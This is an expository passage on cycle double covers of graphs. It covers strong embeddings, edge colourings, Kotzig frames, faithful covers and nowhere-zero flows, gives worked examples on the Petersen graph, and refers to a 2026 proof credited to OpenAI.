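Twists can turn any embedding of a cubic graph into any other, so if the graph has a cover, some sequence of twists reaches it. The difficulty is finding that sequence. An edge in the second row is easy to repair. An edge in the third row can sometimes be repaired in two steps. If its two passes alternate around the face with those of another singular edge, twisting one edge moves the other into the second row. But the process can get stuck when the only singular edges left are third-row edges whose passes don't alternate. Twisting those edges doesn't help, and the only other move is to merge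 two faces, which creates more singular edges. Nobody found a general rule for choosing merges that would eventually eliminate all the singular edges.

Ghanbari and Šámal (2025), in *Approximate cycle double cover*, proved that every bridgeless cubic graph with n vertices has an embedding with at most n/10 singular edges, or one edge in fifteen. By a theorem of Kaiser, Král' and Norine, such a graph has two perfect matchings M and N (sets of edges that meet every vertex exactly once) with at most n/10 edges in common. The edges outside M form disjoint cycles, and so do the edges that belong to exactly one of M and N. No two of these cycles pass through a vertex along the same two edges, and Ghanbari and Šámal show that any collection of cycles with this property can be made faces of an embedding. In that embedding, only the edges common to M and N can be singular.

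The bound is n/10 rather than zero because the remaining faces may not be cycles. For example, the two disjoint pentagons of the Petersen graph belong to no cycle double cover. They extend to an embedding, but every such embedding has a singular edge.

### Graphs and surfaces settled before 2026

According to his letter in Zhang, Tutte proved one of the earliest results, that every cubic graph with a proper 3-edge-colouring has a cycle double cover, in a paper called "On the imbedding of linear graphs in surfaces". By the equivalence for cubic graphs, these covers correspond to strong embeddings.

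For graphs of higher degree, some of the known examples came from work on minimum genus. The complete graph on n vertices has an orientable embedding in which every face is a triangle if n leaves a remainder of 0, 3, 4 or 7 when divided by 12. The complete bipartite graph, which joins each of m vertices to each of n others, has an orientable embedding in which every face is a 4-cycle if m and n are at least 2 and (m − 2)(n − 2) is divisible by 4. In 2009 Ellingham and Zha still remarked that not many graphs were known to have strong embeddings.

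Other results concern graphs that fit on a particular surface. In the 1990s Xiaoya Zha proved the strong embedding conjecture for 2-connected graphs that fit on a surface with two handles, and then for those that fit on a surface with five crosscaps. A crosscap is the non-orientable counterpart of a handle, made by cutting out a disc and joining opposite points of the hole's rim. In these theorems the strong embedding may lie on a different surface from the original drawing. Ellingham and Zha later proved that every 2-connected cubic graph on the projective plane, which has one crosscap, has a strong embedding on an orientable surface. The strong embedding conjecture doesn't require the surface to be orientable.

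For cubic graphs, Mohar obtained much larger bounds from Huck's theorem on girth. Huck's reductions can be carried out within a given surface, so if that surface holds a counterexample, it also holds a cubic one with girth at least 12 and therefore at least 126 vertices. If this graph has n vertices, it has 3n/2 edges, and its face lengths add up to 3n. Every face has length at least 12, so there are at most n/4 faces. The Euler characteristic is then at most n − 3n/2 + n/4 = −n/4, which is at most −31.5, so the surface has at least 17 handles if it is orientable and at least 34 crosscaps if it is not. Every bridgeless cubic graph that fits on a surface with at most 16 handles or 33 crosscaps therefore has a strong embedding on some surface.

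### The position after July 2026

The 2026 proof made all such limits unnecessary for cubic graphs. Every connected bridgeless cubic graph has a cover, so it has a strong embedding, and the minimum number of singular edges is always zero. Mohar had asked how hard it is to decide whether a given cubic graph has a strong embedding on some surface. It is now enough to check that the graph is connected and has no bridge.

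The strong embedding conjecture still appears to be open for graphs with vertices of higher degree. Oum listed it as open in August 2026, and no proof seems to have appeared since. A proof would have to find a cover whose corners form a single ring at every vertex, which the Cycle Double Cover theorem does not guarantee.

Surfaces do not appear in OpenAI's proof, but Hušek and Šámal showed that its equations can be read as a choice of which edges to twist. This choice is made for the whole graph at once, rather than by repairing an embedding one edge at a time.

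## Covering through edge colourings

The oldest way of finding a cover uses a proper 3-edge-colouring of a cubic graph and does not involve surfaces. The cover consists of the cycles formed by each pair of colours. Snarks have no such colouring, but from the 1980s onwards several mathematicians looked for snarks close enough to being colourable for a similar construction to work.

### What Tutte and Szekeres proved

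OpenAI credits this construction to Szekeres, who gave it on the first page of the 1973 paper. Tutte had already gone further about 25 years earlier, in the paper that he mentioned to Fleischner. Zhang restates two theorems from it in modern terms. Both concern orientable covers. A k-CDC is orientable if we can direct the edges of each even subgraph so that as many edges enter each vertex as leave it, and so that the two even subgraphs containing any given edge run along it in opposite directions. Tutte's theorems are:

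- A cubic graph has an orientable 3-CDC exactly when it is bipartite, meaning that its vertices split into two sides and every edge joins one side to the other.
- A cubic graph has an orientable 4-CDC exactly when it has a proper 3-edge-colouring.

For the first theorem, suppose that the graph is bipartite, and call the sides left and right. By a 1916 theorem of Dénes Kőnig, it has a proper 3-edge-colouring in red, blue and green. In the red-blue cycles, we direct red edges from left to right and blue edges from right to left. In the blue-green cycles, we direct blue edges from left to right and green edges from right to left, and in the green-red cycles, we direct green edges from left to right and red edges from right to left. Each edge is then used once in each direction. For example, if we colour the edges of a cube by their three directions in space, each pair of colours forms two opposite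 faces.

Conversely, a cubic graph with an orientable 3-CDC is bipartite. At each vertex, the three even subgraphs have degrees of 0 or 2 that add up to 6, so each uses two of the edges and misses one. Number each edge after the subgraph that misses it. If subgraph 3 enters a vertex along edge 1 and leaves along edge 2, then subgraph 1 must enter along edge 2 and leave along edge 3, and subgraph 2 must enter along edge 3 and leave along edge 1. So every vertex has either the rotation 1→2→3→1 or its reverse. A subgraph that enters a vertex along an edge leaves the neighbouring vertex along that edge, so neighbouring vertices have opposite rotations, and the two rotations give the bipartition.

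For the second theorem, start with a proper 3-edge-colouring and direct every red-blue, blue-green and green-red cycle either way round. Choose a reference direction for each edge. Let f be 1 on an edge if the red-blue cycle follows the reference direction there, −1 if it goes against it, and 0 if the edge is green. Define g and h in the same way for the other two pairs of colours. Now consider the four combinations

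(f + g + h)/2, (f − g − h)/2, (g − f − h)/2 and (h − f − g)/2.

On any edge, exactly two of f, g and h are nonzero. If their values are p and q, the four combinations are (p + q)/2, (p − q)/2, −(p − q)/2 and −(p + q)/2 in some order. Since p and q are each 1 or −1, one of these is 1, one is −1 and the other two are 0. Each combination has equal inflow and outflow at every vertex, so it describes a directed even subgraph, and together the four form an orientable 4-CDC. The three 4-cycles of K4 give the four triangles, whichever directions we choose. The converse follows from a theorem of Jaeger, which does not need the directions.

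### Three even subgraphs or four

In his 1985 survey, Jaeger showed that having a proper 3-edge-colouring, having a 3-CDC and having a 4-CDC are equivalent for a loopless cubic graph. Oum gives a short proof. The usual construction turns a colouring into a 3-CDC, which is also a 4-CDC because the definition allows up to four even subgraphs. Two more steps are needed to get from a 4-CDC back to a colouring.

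A 4-CDC with even subgraphs C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ becomes a 3-CDC when C₁ is added modulo 2 to each of the others. If an edge lies in C₁ and one other subgraph, say C₂, it cancels from C₁ + C₂ but lies in C₁ + C₃ and C₁ + C₄. An edge outside C₁ lies in two of the others, and adding C₁ does not affect it. Each edge therefore lies in exactly two of the three sums. In K4, adding one triangle to each of the other three gives the three 4-cycles.

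A 3-CDC gives a colouring in which each edge is assigned the number of the even subgraph that does not contain it. Each even subgraph omits exactly one edge at every vertex, as in the proof of Tutte's first theorem, so the three edges at a vertex have different colours.

We can also prove this equivalence with labels, which helps to explain why the 2026 proof uses eight even subgraphs. We name the four even subgraphs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and label each edge with the names of the two that contain it. At a cubic vertex, the labels have the form {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Adding the two names in each label modulo 2 gives a + b, b + c and a + c, which are nonzero and distinct. Only three two-bit vectors are nonzero, so these sums form a proper 3-edge-colouring. Three-bit names allow eight even subgraphs and seven nonzero sums, so the sums need not form a 3-edge-colouring. OpenAI describes its labelling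 as a relaxed form of colouring. An ordinary colouring is the special case that uses only three names, 0, x and y, with {0, x} for red, {0, y} for blue and {x, y} for green.

### The Petersen graph as a test case

The Petersen graph has no proper 3-edge-colouring, so by Jaeger's theorem it has no 4-CDC. To prove that no such colouring exists, suppose there were one. The edges of any two colours would form cycles of even length that together pass through all ten vertices. The graph has no cycle shorter than 5, so if there were more than one cycle, there would be two of length 5, which is odd. The edges would therefore have to form a single cycle of length 10.

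Let v₀ to v₉ be the vertices in order around this cycle. Each vertex has one further edge, a chord, which must join it to a vertex at least four steps away around the cycle, because a shorter chord would close a cycle of length 4 or less. If every chord joined opposite vertices, then v₀v₅ and v₁v₆ would form a 4-cycle with two edges of the long cycle. So some chord joins vertices four steps apart, say v₀ and v₄. The chord at v₅ must then go to v₉, v₀ or v₁, but v₀ already has its chord, and a chord to v₉ or v₁ would close a 4-cycle. So there is no cycle of length 10, and hence no colouring.

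The graph does have a 5-CDC. Draw it with an outer pentagon 0-1-2-3-4, an inner pentagon 5-7-9-6-8, and spokes joining 0 to 5, 1 to 6, 2 to 7, 3 to 8 and 4 to 9. These five cycles cover every edge twice:

| Name | Cycle | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0-1-2-7-5 | 5 |
| B | 0-4-3-8-5 | 5 |
| C | 0-1-6-9-4 | 5 |
| D | 2-3-8-6-9-7 | 6 |
| E | 1-2-3-4-9-7-5-8-6 | 9 |

For example, the spoke 05 lies in A and B, and the inner edge 57 lies in A and E. Five is therefore the smallest number that could work for every bridgeless graph, but it is still unknown whether it does.

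E passes through every vertex except 0, so every edge of the graph has at least one end on E, which makes E a dominating cycle. In order around E from edge 12, its nine edges also lie in A, D, B, C, D, A, B, D and C. These letters give the edges four colours, with consecutive edges always different. In *Graph Puzzles III.1*, Ulyanov (2026) used a colouring of this kind to prove that every cubic graph with a dominating cycle has a 5-CDC that includes that cycle.

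Removing the edges of a dominating cycle leaves only single edges with both ends on the cycle and single vertices with three edges to it. Ulyanov colours the cycle with four colours so that consecutive edges differ and each colour appears at zero or two ends of each leftover piece. For each colour, the edges of that colour form an even subgraph together with the paths that join their ends through the leftover pieces. Each leftover edge lies in two of these subgraphs because two different colours meet at its end on the cycle. Each edge of the cycle lies in only one, so the cycle itself is added to cover it a second time. Ulyanov credits the proof that such a colouring always exists essentially to GPT 5.6 Pro. The method needs only one cycle with a suitable colouring, so it works for some snarks, but it doesn't apply to graphs with no dominating cycle.

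### Hamilton paths and odd cycles

The Petersen graph is also close to colourable in another way. It has no cycle through all ten vertices, but it has a Hamilton path, which visits every vertex exactly once, such as 0-1-2-3-4-9-7-5-8-6. In 1986 Michael Tarsi proved that every bridgeless graph with a Hamilton path has a 6-CDC, and Goddyn published a simpler proof in 1989.

To see how close such a cubic graph is to having a proper 3-edge-colouring, suppose it has a Hamilton path from x to y. If x and y are adjacent, the edge between them closes the path into a cycle through every vertex. A cubic graph has an even number of vertices, so we can alternate two colours around this cycle and give the remaining edges the third. If x and y are not adjacent, we choose an edge at each that the path does not use and put a new vertex in the middle of it. We then extend the path to the two new vertices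 and join them by an edge. The enlarged cubic graph has a cycle through all its vertices, so it has a proper 3-edge-colouring.

Suppose the new edge is red. The blue and green edges form cycles of even length that together pass through every vertex. We recover the original graph by deleting the new edge and erasing the two new vertices. Erasing each vertex shortens its cycle by one. If both vertices were on the same cycle, that cycle still has even length, so the original graph is colourable. Otherwise, exactly two cycles now have odd length.

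The oddness of a bridgeless cubic graph is the smallest number of odd cycles in a set of disjoint cycles that together pass through every vertex. Such a set always exists, by a theorem Julius Petersen proved in 1891. Oddness is always even, because a cubic graph has an even number of vertices. It is zero exactly when the graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring. Every bridgeless cubic graph with a Hamilton path has oddness 0 or 2. The Petersen graph has oddness 2, and two disjoint pentagons pass through all its vertices.

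Andreas Huck and Martin Kochol proved in 1995 that every bridgeless cubic graph of oddness at most 2 has a 5-CDC. For cubic graphs, this improved Tarsi's result from six even subgraphs to five and extended it to graphs with no Hamilton path. Huck published a computer-assisted proof in 2001 that bridgeless cubic graphs of oddness 4 have cycle double covers, and Roland Häggkvist and Sean McGuinness published an independent proof in 2005. *Shortest cycle covers and cycle double covers with large 2-regular subgraphs* (2013) still lists oddness 2 and 4 as the known cases.

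Even oddness 4 is rare among small snarks. All 64 million snarks listed by Brinkmann and colleagues have oddness 2, so each has a 5-CDC by the theorem of Huck and Kochol. Among snarks in which separating two cycles requires removing four edges, the smallest with oddness 4 have 44 vertices (*Smallest snarks with oddness 4 and cyclic connectivity 4 have order 44*, 2017).

But oddness has no upper limit, so proving the conjecture for one value at a time could never settle it. Replacing every vertex of a bridgeless cubic graph on n vertices with a copy of the Petersen graph minus one vertex gives a graph of oddness at least n. Each copy has nine vertices and three edges leading out. Any set of disjoint cycles through every vertex of the new graph uses either none or two of these three edges. If it uses none, cycles inside the copy cover all nine vertices, so at least one has odd length. If it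 uses two, shrinking everything outside the copy to a point gives a set of disjoint cycles through all ten vertices of the Petersen graph. Such a set always consists of two pentagons, one of which avoids the shrunken point and so lies inside the copy. Every copy therefore contains an odd cycle, which makes at least n odd cycles in total.

The reduction to a smallest counterexample excludes these graphs, because each copy is attached by only three edges. However, in 2015 Robert Lukoťka, Edita Máčajová, Ján Mazák and Martin Škoviera constructed graphs of arbitrarily large oddness in which separating two cycles requires removing six edges.

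### Kotzig graphs and frames

We can look for a well-coloured graph inside the uncolourable one instead of counting odd cycles. A Kotzig graph is a cubic graph with a proper 3-edge-colouring in which the edges of any two colours form a single cycle through every vertex. The smallest is two vertices joined by three parallel edges. K4 is another, since each pair of colours gives one of its 4-cycles. Replacing some of a graph's edges with longer paths gives a subdivision of the graph.

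Goddyn, in his 1988 thesis, and Häggkvist and Klas Markström, in 2006, proved that a cubic graph G has a 6-CDC if it contains a subdivision H of a Kotzig graph that includes every vertex of G. Ye and Zhang (2011), in *Cycle Double Covers and Semi-Kotzig Frame*, give the history and a more general theorem. The basic case has a short proof:

1. Colour each path of H with the colour of the Kotzig edge it replaces. Each vertex inside such a path has degree 2 in H, and we give it the colour of the path. Every edge of G outside H joins two of these vertices.
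2. Assign each outside edge to a pair of colours that includes the colours of both its ends. If the ends have the same colour, either of the two pairs containing it will do.
3. For each pair of colours, the paths of those colours form a single cycle. Every outside edge assigned to the pair has both ends on this cycle, so it is a chord.
4. The ends of the chords divide the cycle into an even number of segments. Mark these alternately light and dark. All the chords and the light segments form one even subgraph, because one chord and one light segment meet at every chord end. All the chords and the dark segments form another. Together, the two cover each chord twice and the cycle once. If there are no chords, use the cycle on its own.
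5. Repeat this for all three pairs of colours, which gives at most six even subgraphs. Each outside edge belongs to one pair, which covers it twice. Each edge of H has a colour that belongs to two pairs, and each of these covers it once.

The Petersen graph contains a suitable subdivision of K4. Its corners are 0, 1, 4 and 5, and it consists of the 9-cycle E and the three edges at vertex 0. Colour the edge 01 and the path 4-9-7-5 red, the edge 04 and the path 5-8-6-1 blue, and the edge 05 and the path 1-2-3-4 green. The outside edges are 27, 69 and 38, and each joins paths of two different colours, so each pair of colours has one chord:

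| Colours | Cycle | Chord | Cycles in the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0-1-2-3-4-9-7-5 | 27 | 2-3-4-9-7 and 0-1-2-7-5 |
| Red and blue | 0-1-6-8-5-7-9-4 | 69 | 5-7-9-6-8 and 0-1-6-9-4 |
| Green and blue | 0-4-3-2-1-6-8-5 | 38 | 1-2-3-8-6 and 0-4-3-8-5 |

The result is the cover by six pentagons that also comes from the projective plane.

Not every cubic graph contains a Kotzig subdivision through all its vertices, so Häggkvist and Markström allowed H to have several pieces. A Kotzig frame includes every vertex of G, and each of its pieces is either a cycle of even length or a subdivision of a Kotzig graph. An even number of outside edges must also leave each piece. If every piece is a cycle, the graph is colourable. The frame method therefore includes both ordinary colourings and the construction with a single Kotzig subdivision.

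With more than one piece, step 3 can fail because an outside edge may join cycles in different pieces, so that it is not a chord of either. The alternation in step 4 still works if the edges assigned to each pair of colours have an even number of ends on each cycle of that pair. But assigning an edge affects the count at both its ends, so correcting the count in one piece can make a count in another piece odd.

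Häggkvist and Markström found an assignment whenever at most one piece is a Kotzig subdivision and the rest are cycles. Ye and Zhang extended this to a larger class, semi-Kotzig graphs. In these graphs, two of the three pairs of colours each form a single cycle through every vertex, and still do after we swap the colours on any of the cycles formed by the third pair. *Cycle Double Covers via Kotzig Graphs* (Fleischner, Häggkvist and Hoffmann-Ostenhof, 2017) allows two Kotzig pieces, or any number if the pieces are suitably connected to each other.

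Proving the full conjecture by this method requires showing that the graphs in question have frames and that every frame has a suitable assignment. Neither had been proved. Some cubic graphs that stay connected after the removal of any two vertices have no Kotzig frame. Fleischner and colleagues conjectured that a frame always exists if separating two cycles takes at least four edges, and they knew of no exception. This case is enough because a smallest counterexample to the full conjecture has this property. They also reduced the assignment problem to a conjecture about colouring a smaller graph with three vertices for each piece of the frame, but proved that conjecture only in special cases.

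Häggkvist and Markström conjectured that H could come from any connected, colourable cubic graph, not just a Kotzig graph, which would also make suitable subgraphs easier to find. Ye and Zhang pointed out that such an H always exists in a cubic graph where at least four edges must be removed to separate two cycles. In such a graph, we can choose disjoint cycles that together cover every vertex, so that shrinking each cycle to a point gives a graph with two spanning trees that share no edges. We can then delete some edges of the first tree so that every cycle has an even number of edges leading out, while the second tree keeps the graph connected. Erasing the vertices of degree 2 leaves the chosen cycles with even length, so the graph is colourable.

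The weaker requirement on H therefore makes the conjecture equivalent to the statement that every bridgeless cubic graph has a 6-CDC, which is stronger than the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. Finding H is no longer the difficulty, but the construction of the cover can fail, because two colours may form several cycles in H and an edge outside H may join two of them. The 2026 proof doesn't settle this version, since its cover may have up to eight even subgraphs and a 6-CDC allows only six.

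### Prescribing how often to cover each edge

A faithful cover is a list of cycles in which each edge e occurs exactly w(e) times, where the weight w(e) is a non-negative whole number chosen in advance. A cycle double cover is the case where every weight is 2. Allowing other weights makes induction easier, because we can remove a cycle from the problem by subtracting 1 from the weight of each of its edges.

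Seymour identified two conditions that the weights must satisfy. Divide the vertices into two groups in any way, and consider the edges that run between them, which form an edge cut:

- The total weight of the cut must be even, because every cycle crosses it an even number of times.
- No edge may have more than half the total weight of the cut, because a cycle that crosses along that edge must return along another.

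If every weight is 2, the first condition always holds, and the second holds exactly when the graph has no bridge.

The two conditions are not sufficient in general. The Petersen graph satisfies both when its spokes have weight 2 and the edges of its two pentagons have weight 1, but it has no faithful cover with these weights. Adding the two pentagons to such a cover would give a cycle double cover containing both pentagons, and none exists. Seymour conjectured that the conditions are sufficient if every weight is even, which would imply the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

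Cubic graphs with a proper 3-edge-colouring do not have this problem when every weight is 1 or 2. Seymour's first condition then implies that the edges of weight 1 form an even subgraph W. Adding W modulo 2 to each of the three even subgraphs in the 3-CDC given by the colouring produces the required cover. An edge outside W still lies in two of the subgraphs, while an edge of W, which lay in two, now lies only in the third. So in a colourable graph, unlike the Petersen graph, every set of disjoint cycles belongs to some cycle double cover.

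Seymour also proved that the two conditions are sufficient for a faithful cover in every planar graph, with any weights. In *Graphs with the circuit cover property*, Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang (1994) showed that the conditions are sufficient for all weights on a graph if and only if the graph contains no subdivision of the Petersen graph.

One direction follows from the counterexample above. If a graph contains a subdivision of the Petersen graph, we can give the edges of the subdivision the same weights of 1 and 2, and every other edge weight 0. The conditions still hold, but a faithful cover of this graph would give one of the Petersen graph, which is impossible. The other direction is harder to prove, and it implies that every bridgeless graph with no Petersen subdivision has a cycle double cover. Zhang says he and Brian Alspach announced this result for cubic graphs in 1986. Chan notes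 that Huck later found a polynomial-time method for constructing a 5-CDC of these cubic graphs.

The proof that Alspach and Zhang announced in 1986 for cubic graphs without a Petersen subdivision appears to cover no snarks, although it was reasonable to hope that it would cover some. In 1966 Tutte had made a conjecture whose cubic case states that every bridgeless cubic graph without a Petersen subdivision has a proper 3-edge-colouring. *The extremal function for Petersen minors* (2015) reports that Edwards, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas had announced a proof of this case. Every snark therefore contains a Petersen subdivision, and the cubic graphs covered by Alspach and Zhang's proof all belong to the class that Tutte had dealt with in the 1940s.

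## Nowhere-zero flows and the fourfold cover of 1983

No snark has a proper 3-edge-colouring, but every snark has a looser kind of labelling called a nowhere-zero flow. By 1976 two mathematicians had independently proved that every bridgeless graph has one with only seven possible values. In 1983 one of them, François Jaeger, and two colleagues used this theorem to prove that every such graph has a collection of cycles covering each edge exactly four times. The corresponding result for two was not proved until 2026.

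### Integer flows and group flows

A flow on a graph gives each edge a direction and a number so that, at every vertex, the numbers on the outgoing edges have the same total as the numbers on the incoming edges. A negative number means flow against the edge's direction. Reversing an edge and changing the sign of its number gives the same flow, so the choice of directions doesn't matter. For an integer k ≥ 2, an integer k-flow uses only integers strictly between −k and k. A flow is nowhere-zero if no edge has the value 0.

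In a flow, the total entering any set of vertices equals the total leaving it. A bridge is the only edge between some set of vertices and the rest of the graph, so its value must be 0. A graph with a bridge therefore has no nowhere-zero flow.

The values of a flow can come from any abelian group, not only the integers. An abelian group is a set whose elements we can add in any order and subtract, such as the integers modulo k or strings of bits of a fixed length added modulo 2. Every string of bits is its own negative, so the directions of the edges do not matter and the labels at each vertex only have to add up to zero. The edges with a 1 in any given position then form an even subgraph. A nowhere-zero three-bit flow is therefore the same as three even subgraphs that together contain every edge.

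Tutte introduced nowhere-zero flows as a counterpart to map colouring. If we colour the faces of a plane graph with elements of a group so that the two faces along each edge have different colours, we can label each directed edge with the colour on its left minus the colour on its right. These differences cancel as we go round a vertex, so the labels form a nowhere-zero flow. As *Many flows in the group connectivity setting* (2020) explains, each nowhere-zero flow in a group of k elements comes from exactly k colourings. For a given plane graph, the number of colourings depends only on the number of colours, so the number of these flows depends only on the size of the group.

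In the early 1950s Tutte proved that the same is true of every graph. He also proved that a graph has a nowhere-zero flow in a group of k elements exactly when it has a nowhere-zero integer k-flow.

*Graph polynomials and their applications I* (2008) sketches a proof of the statement about groups, which removes one edge at a time. Let F(G) be the number of nowhere-zero flows on G in some group of k elements, and let e be an edge that is not a loop. Contracting e gives a smaller graph G/e. Every nowhere-zero flow on G/e extends to G in exactly one way, because the value on e has to balance the flow at its ends. If this value is not 0, we have a nowhere-zero flow on G. If it is 0, we have a nowhere-zero flow on G − e, the graph with e deleted. So

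F(G) = F(G/e) − F(G − e).

A loop can take any of the k − 1 nonzero values, and a graph with no edges has exactly one flow. Repeating these steps determines F(G), and the calculation uses k but nothing else about the group.

We can turn a nowhere-zero flow over the integers modulo k into an integer k-flow. We first write each value as a whole number from 1 to k − 1. The outgoing and incoming totals at a vertex may now differ, but only by a multiple of k. If more flows out of some vertex than into it, we can follow directed edges from there to a vertex where more flows in than out. We reverse every edge on this path and replace its value x with k − x. This reduces the imbalance at each end of the path by k and leaves the imbalance at the vertices in between unchanged. Repeating this step eventually balances every vertex.

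Three-bit strings form a group of eight elements, so a graph has a three-bit flow exactly when it has a nowhere-zero integer 8-flow.

### Why snarks need a third bit

A two-bit flow on a cubic graph is the same as a proper 3-edge-colouring, a correspondence that Hušek and Šámal trace to Tutte's 1949 paper. The nonzero labels are 01, 10 and 11. If two edges at a vertex had the same label, those labels would cancel and the third edge would have the label 00, which a nowhere-zero flow doesn't allow. The three labels at each vertex are therefore all different, so the labels form a proper colouring. Conversely, any proper 3-edge-colouring with the colours 01, 10 and 11 is a two-bit flow, because 01 + 10 + 11 = 00.

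Snarks therefore have no two-bit flow, but a third bit gives seven nonzero labels instead of three. The three labels at a cubic vertex must still all differ. Of the 35 sets of three labels, only seven add up to zero. A three-bit flow on a cubic graph is thus a proper edge colouring with seven colours in which the colours at each vertex form one of these seven sets.

The Petersen graph has such a flow. With its vertices numbered as before, let P consist of the two pentagons 0-1-2-3-4 and 5-7-9-6-8, let Q be the cycle 0-5-7-2-1-6-9-4, and let R be the cycle 0-4-3-8-5. Together these three even subgraphs contain every edge. The three bits of each label record whether the edge lies in P, Q and R:

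| Label | Edges |
|---|---|
| 100 | 01, 23, 68, 79 |
| 010 | 16, 27, 49 |
| 001 | 38 |
| 110 | 12, 57, 69 |
| 101 | 34, 58 |
| 011 | 05 |
| 111 | 04 |

At vertex 0, for example, the labels are 100, 111 and 011, which add up to 000.

### The 8-flow theorem

Tutte conjectured in 1954 that there is a fixed k for which every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero k-flow, and also that k = 5 is enough. Kilpatrick proved the weaker conjecture, with k = 8, in his 1975 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Tutte's First Colour-Cycle Conjecture*. Jaeger proved the same theorem independently in a 1976 conference paper and published it again in a journal in 1979. Both proofs used a matroid theorem of Jack Edmonds. Oum gives a simpler version of the proof that Jaeger published in 1988.

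Suppose that G is 3-edge-connected, meaning that disconnecting it requires removing at least three edges. The proof constructs a three-bit flow as follows:

1. Add a second copy of every edge. Disconnecting the doubled graph requires removing at least six edges.
2. Find three spanning trees of the doubled graph that share no edges. By a theorem that Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams published in 1961, such trees exist if, whenever we divide the vertices into m groups, at least 3(m − 1) edges run between different groups. At least six edges leave each group. Adding these up over all m groups counts each edge twice, so at least 3m edges run between groups, which is more than enough.
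3. Treat the three trees as spanning trees T₁, T₂ and T₃ of G. The doubled graph had only two copies of each edge, so no edge of G lies in all three trees.
4. For each tree Tᵢ, find an even subgraph Fᵢ that contains every edge outside the tree. Adding any such edge to the tree creates exactly one cycle. Let Fᵢ be the sum of all these cycles modulo 2. Each edge outside the tree lies in just one of the cycles, so it cannot cancel.
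5. Label each edge with three bits that record whether it lies in F₁, F₂ and F₃. Every edge lies outside at least one tree and therefore in at least one Fᵢ, so no label is 000.

For K4, we can use the following trees:

| Tree | Edges outside the tree | Even subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 24, 34 | 12, 13, 23 | 1-2-3 |
| 12, 23, 34 | 13, 14, 24 | 1-3-2-4 |
| 12, 13, 14 | 23, 24, 34 | 2-3-4 |

The even subgraph in the middle row also contains the tree edge 23, which lies in all three cycles we add. The labels are then 100 for 12, 110 for 13, 010 for 14, 111 for 23, 011 for 24 and 001 for 34.

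We can extend the theorem to all bridgeless graphs by eliminating two-edge cuts. If removing edges e and f disconnects the graph, we contract e, find a three-bit flow on the smaller graph, and restore e with the same label as f. The flow balances again because the labels on e and f must cancel.

Graphs that stay connected after the removal of any three edges need only two bits. Such a graph has two spanning trees with no edge in common, even without doubling. Every edge lies outside at least one of them, so steps 4 and 5 produce a two-bit flow. *Exponentially many nowhere-zero Z₃-, Z₄-, and Z₆-flows* (2017) notes that Jaeger's proof uses the connectivity only to find these two trees. A two-bit flow gives a double cover, so the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture was known for these graphs by 1979. But this doesn't help with cubic graphs, because removing the three edges at any vertex disconnects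 them.

### Seymour's 6-flow theorem

In 1981 Seymour proved that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero 6-flow. This implies the 8-flow theorem, because values strictly between −6 and 6 are also strictly between −8 and 8. In *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers Part I*, Kintali (2026) obtains a three-bit flow this way, combining Seymour's theorem with Tutte's theorem on groups. OpenAI mentions Seymour's theorem but calls it "unnecessary", because the proof can use the 8-flow theorem directly.

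A 6-flow has no advantage over an 8-flow here, even though it uses fewer values. Each element of a six-element abelian group consists of a bit and a remainder modulo 3, and only the bit gives an even subgraph. The 2026 proof uses three-bit labels, so a 6-flow would first have to be converted into an 8-flow.

### Covering every edge four times

A two-bit flow gives two even subgraphs, C₁ and C₂, that together contain every edge. An edge that lies in only one of them also lies in C₁ + C₂, so these three even subgraphs cover every edge exactly twice. In *Shortest Cycle Cover* (2005), Raspaud uses them to bound the total length of a cover, counting an edge each time it occurs. If the graph has m edges, the three lengths add up to 2m, so the longest is at least 2m/3. Any two of the three subgraphs contain every edge, so leaving out the longest gives a cover of total length at most 4m/3.

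Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger (1983), in *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles*, extended this construction to three bits. Three even subgraphs P, Q and R have seven nonzero linear combinations modulo 2:

P, Q, R, P + Q, P + R, Q + R and P + Q + R.

If P, Q and R come from a three-bit flow, these seven combinations cover every edge exactly four times. Suppose an edge lies in P, and count the empty sum as an eighth combination. The eight combinations form four pairs that differ by P: the empty sum and P, Q and P + Q, R and P + R, and Q + R and P + Q + R. Adding P changes whether a combination contains the edge, so the edge lies in exactly one member of each pair. The empty sum contains no edges, so the four combinations that contain the edge are all among the original seven. An edge outside P must lie in Q or R, and the same argument works with that subgraph in place of P.

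For the flow on the Petersen graph above, the seven even subgraphs have lengths 10, 8, 5, 10, 9, 9 and 9, in the order listed. The total is 60, four times the number of edges. In general, a flow with b bits gives 2ᵇ − 1 even subgraphs that cover every edge 2ᵇ⁻¹ times, so each extra bit doubles the coverage.

Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger also proved that every bridgeless graph with m edges has a cover of total length at most 5m/3, in which every edge occurs at least once. Noga Alon and Michael Tarsi independently proved the same bound. *Short Cycle Covers of Cubic Graphs and Graphs with Minimum Degree Three* (Kaiser, Král' and colleagues, 2009) reports that the 1983 proof uses 8-flows and Alon and Tarsi's uses 6-flows.

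The fourfold cover alone does not quite give this bound. Some sets of three among the seven together contain every edge, but the average total length of these sets is 3 × 4m/7 = 12m/7, which is slightly too long. We can do better by leaving out one of the seven if it is unusually long.

In a bridgeless cubic graph, we can do this by choosing P to be a set of disjoint cycles that together pass through every vertex, so that P contains two thirds of the edges. A lemma used by Kaiser and colleagues lets us choose P so that shrinking each of its cycles to a point leaves a graph with no cut of one or three edges. Jaeger proved that every such graph has a two-bit flow. To get a three-bit flow on the original graph, we extend those two bits to the edges of P, where both may be 0, and add a third bit that is 1 on the edges of P and 0 elsewhere.

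The seven even subgraphs now have total length 4m, and P accounts for 2m/3 of it. The other six have total length 10m/3, and we divide them into two sets:

- Q, R and P + Q
- P + R, Q + R and P + Q + R

An edge missing from every member of one set would have the label 000, and no edge does, so each set covers every edge. The shorter set has total length at most 5m/3. For the flow on the Petersen graph, the two sets have total lengths 23 and 27, and the bound is 25.

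The general bound of 5m/3 stood for about forty years. Song and Zhu (2024), in *Bound on shortest cycle covers*, lowered it to 5m/3 − (log₂ m)/42. For graphs with minimum degree at least 3, they lowered it further, to less than 29m/18. Alon and Tarsi had conjectured a bound of 7m/5, which would imply the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

### Why four and six do not give two

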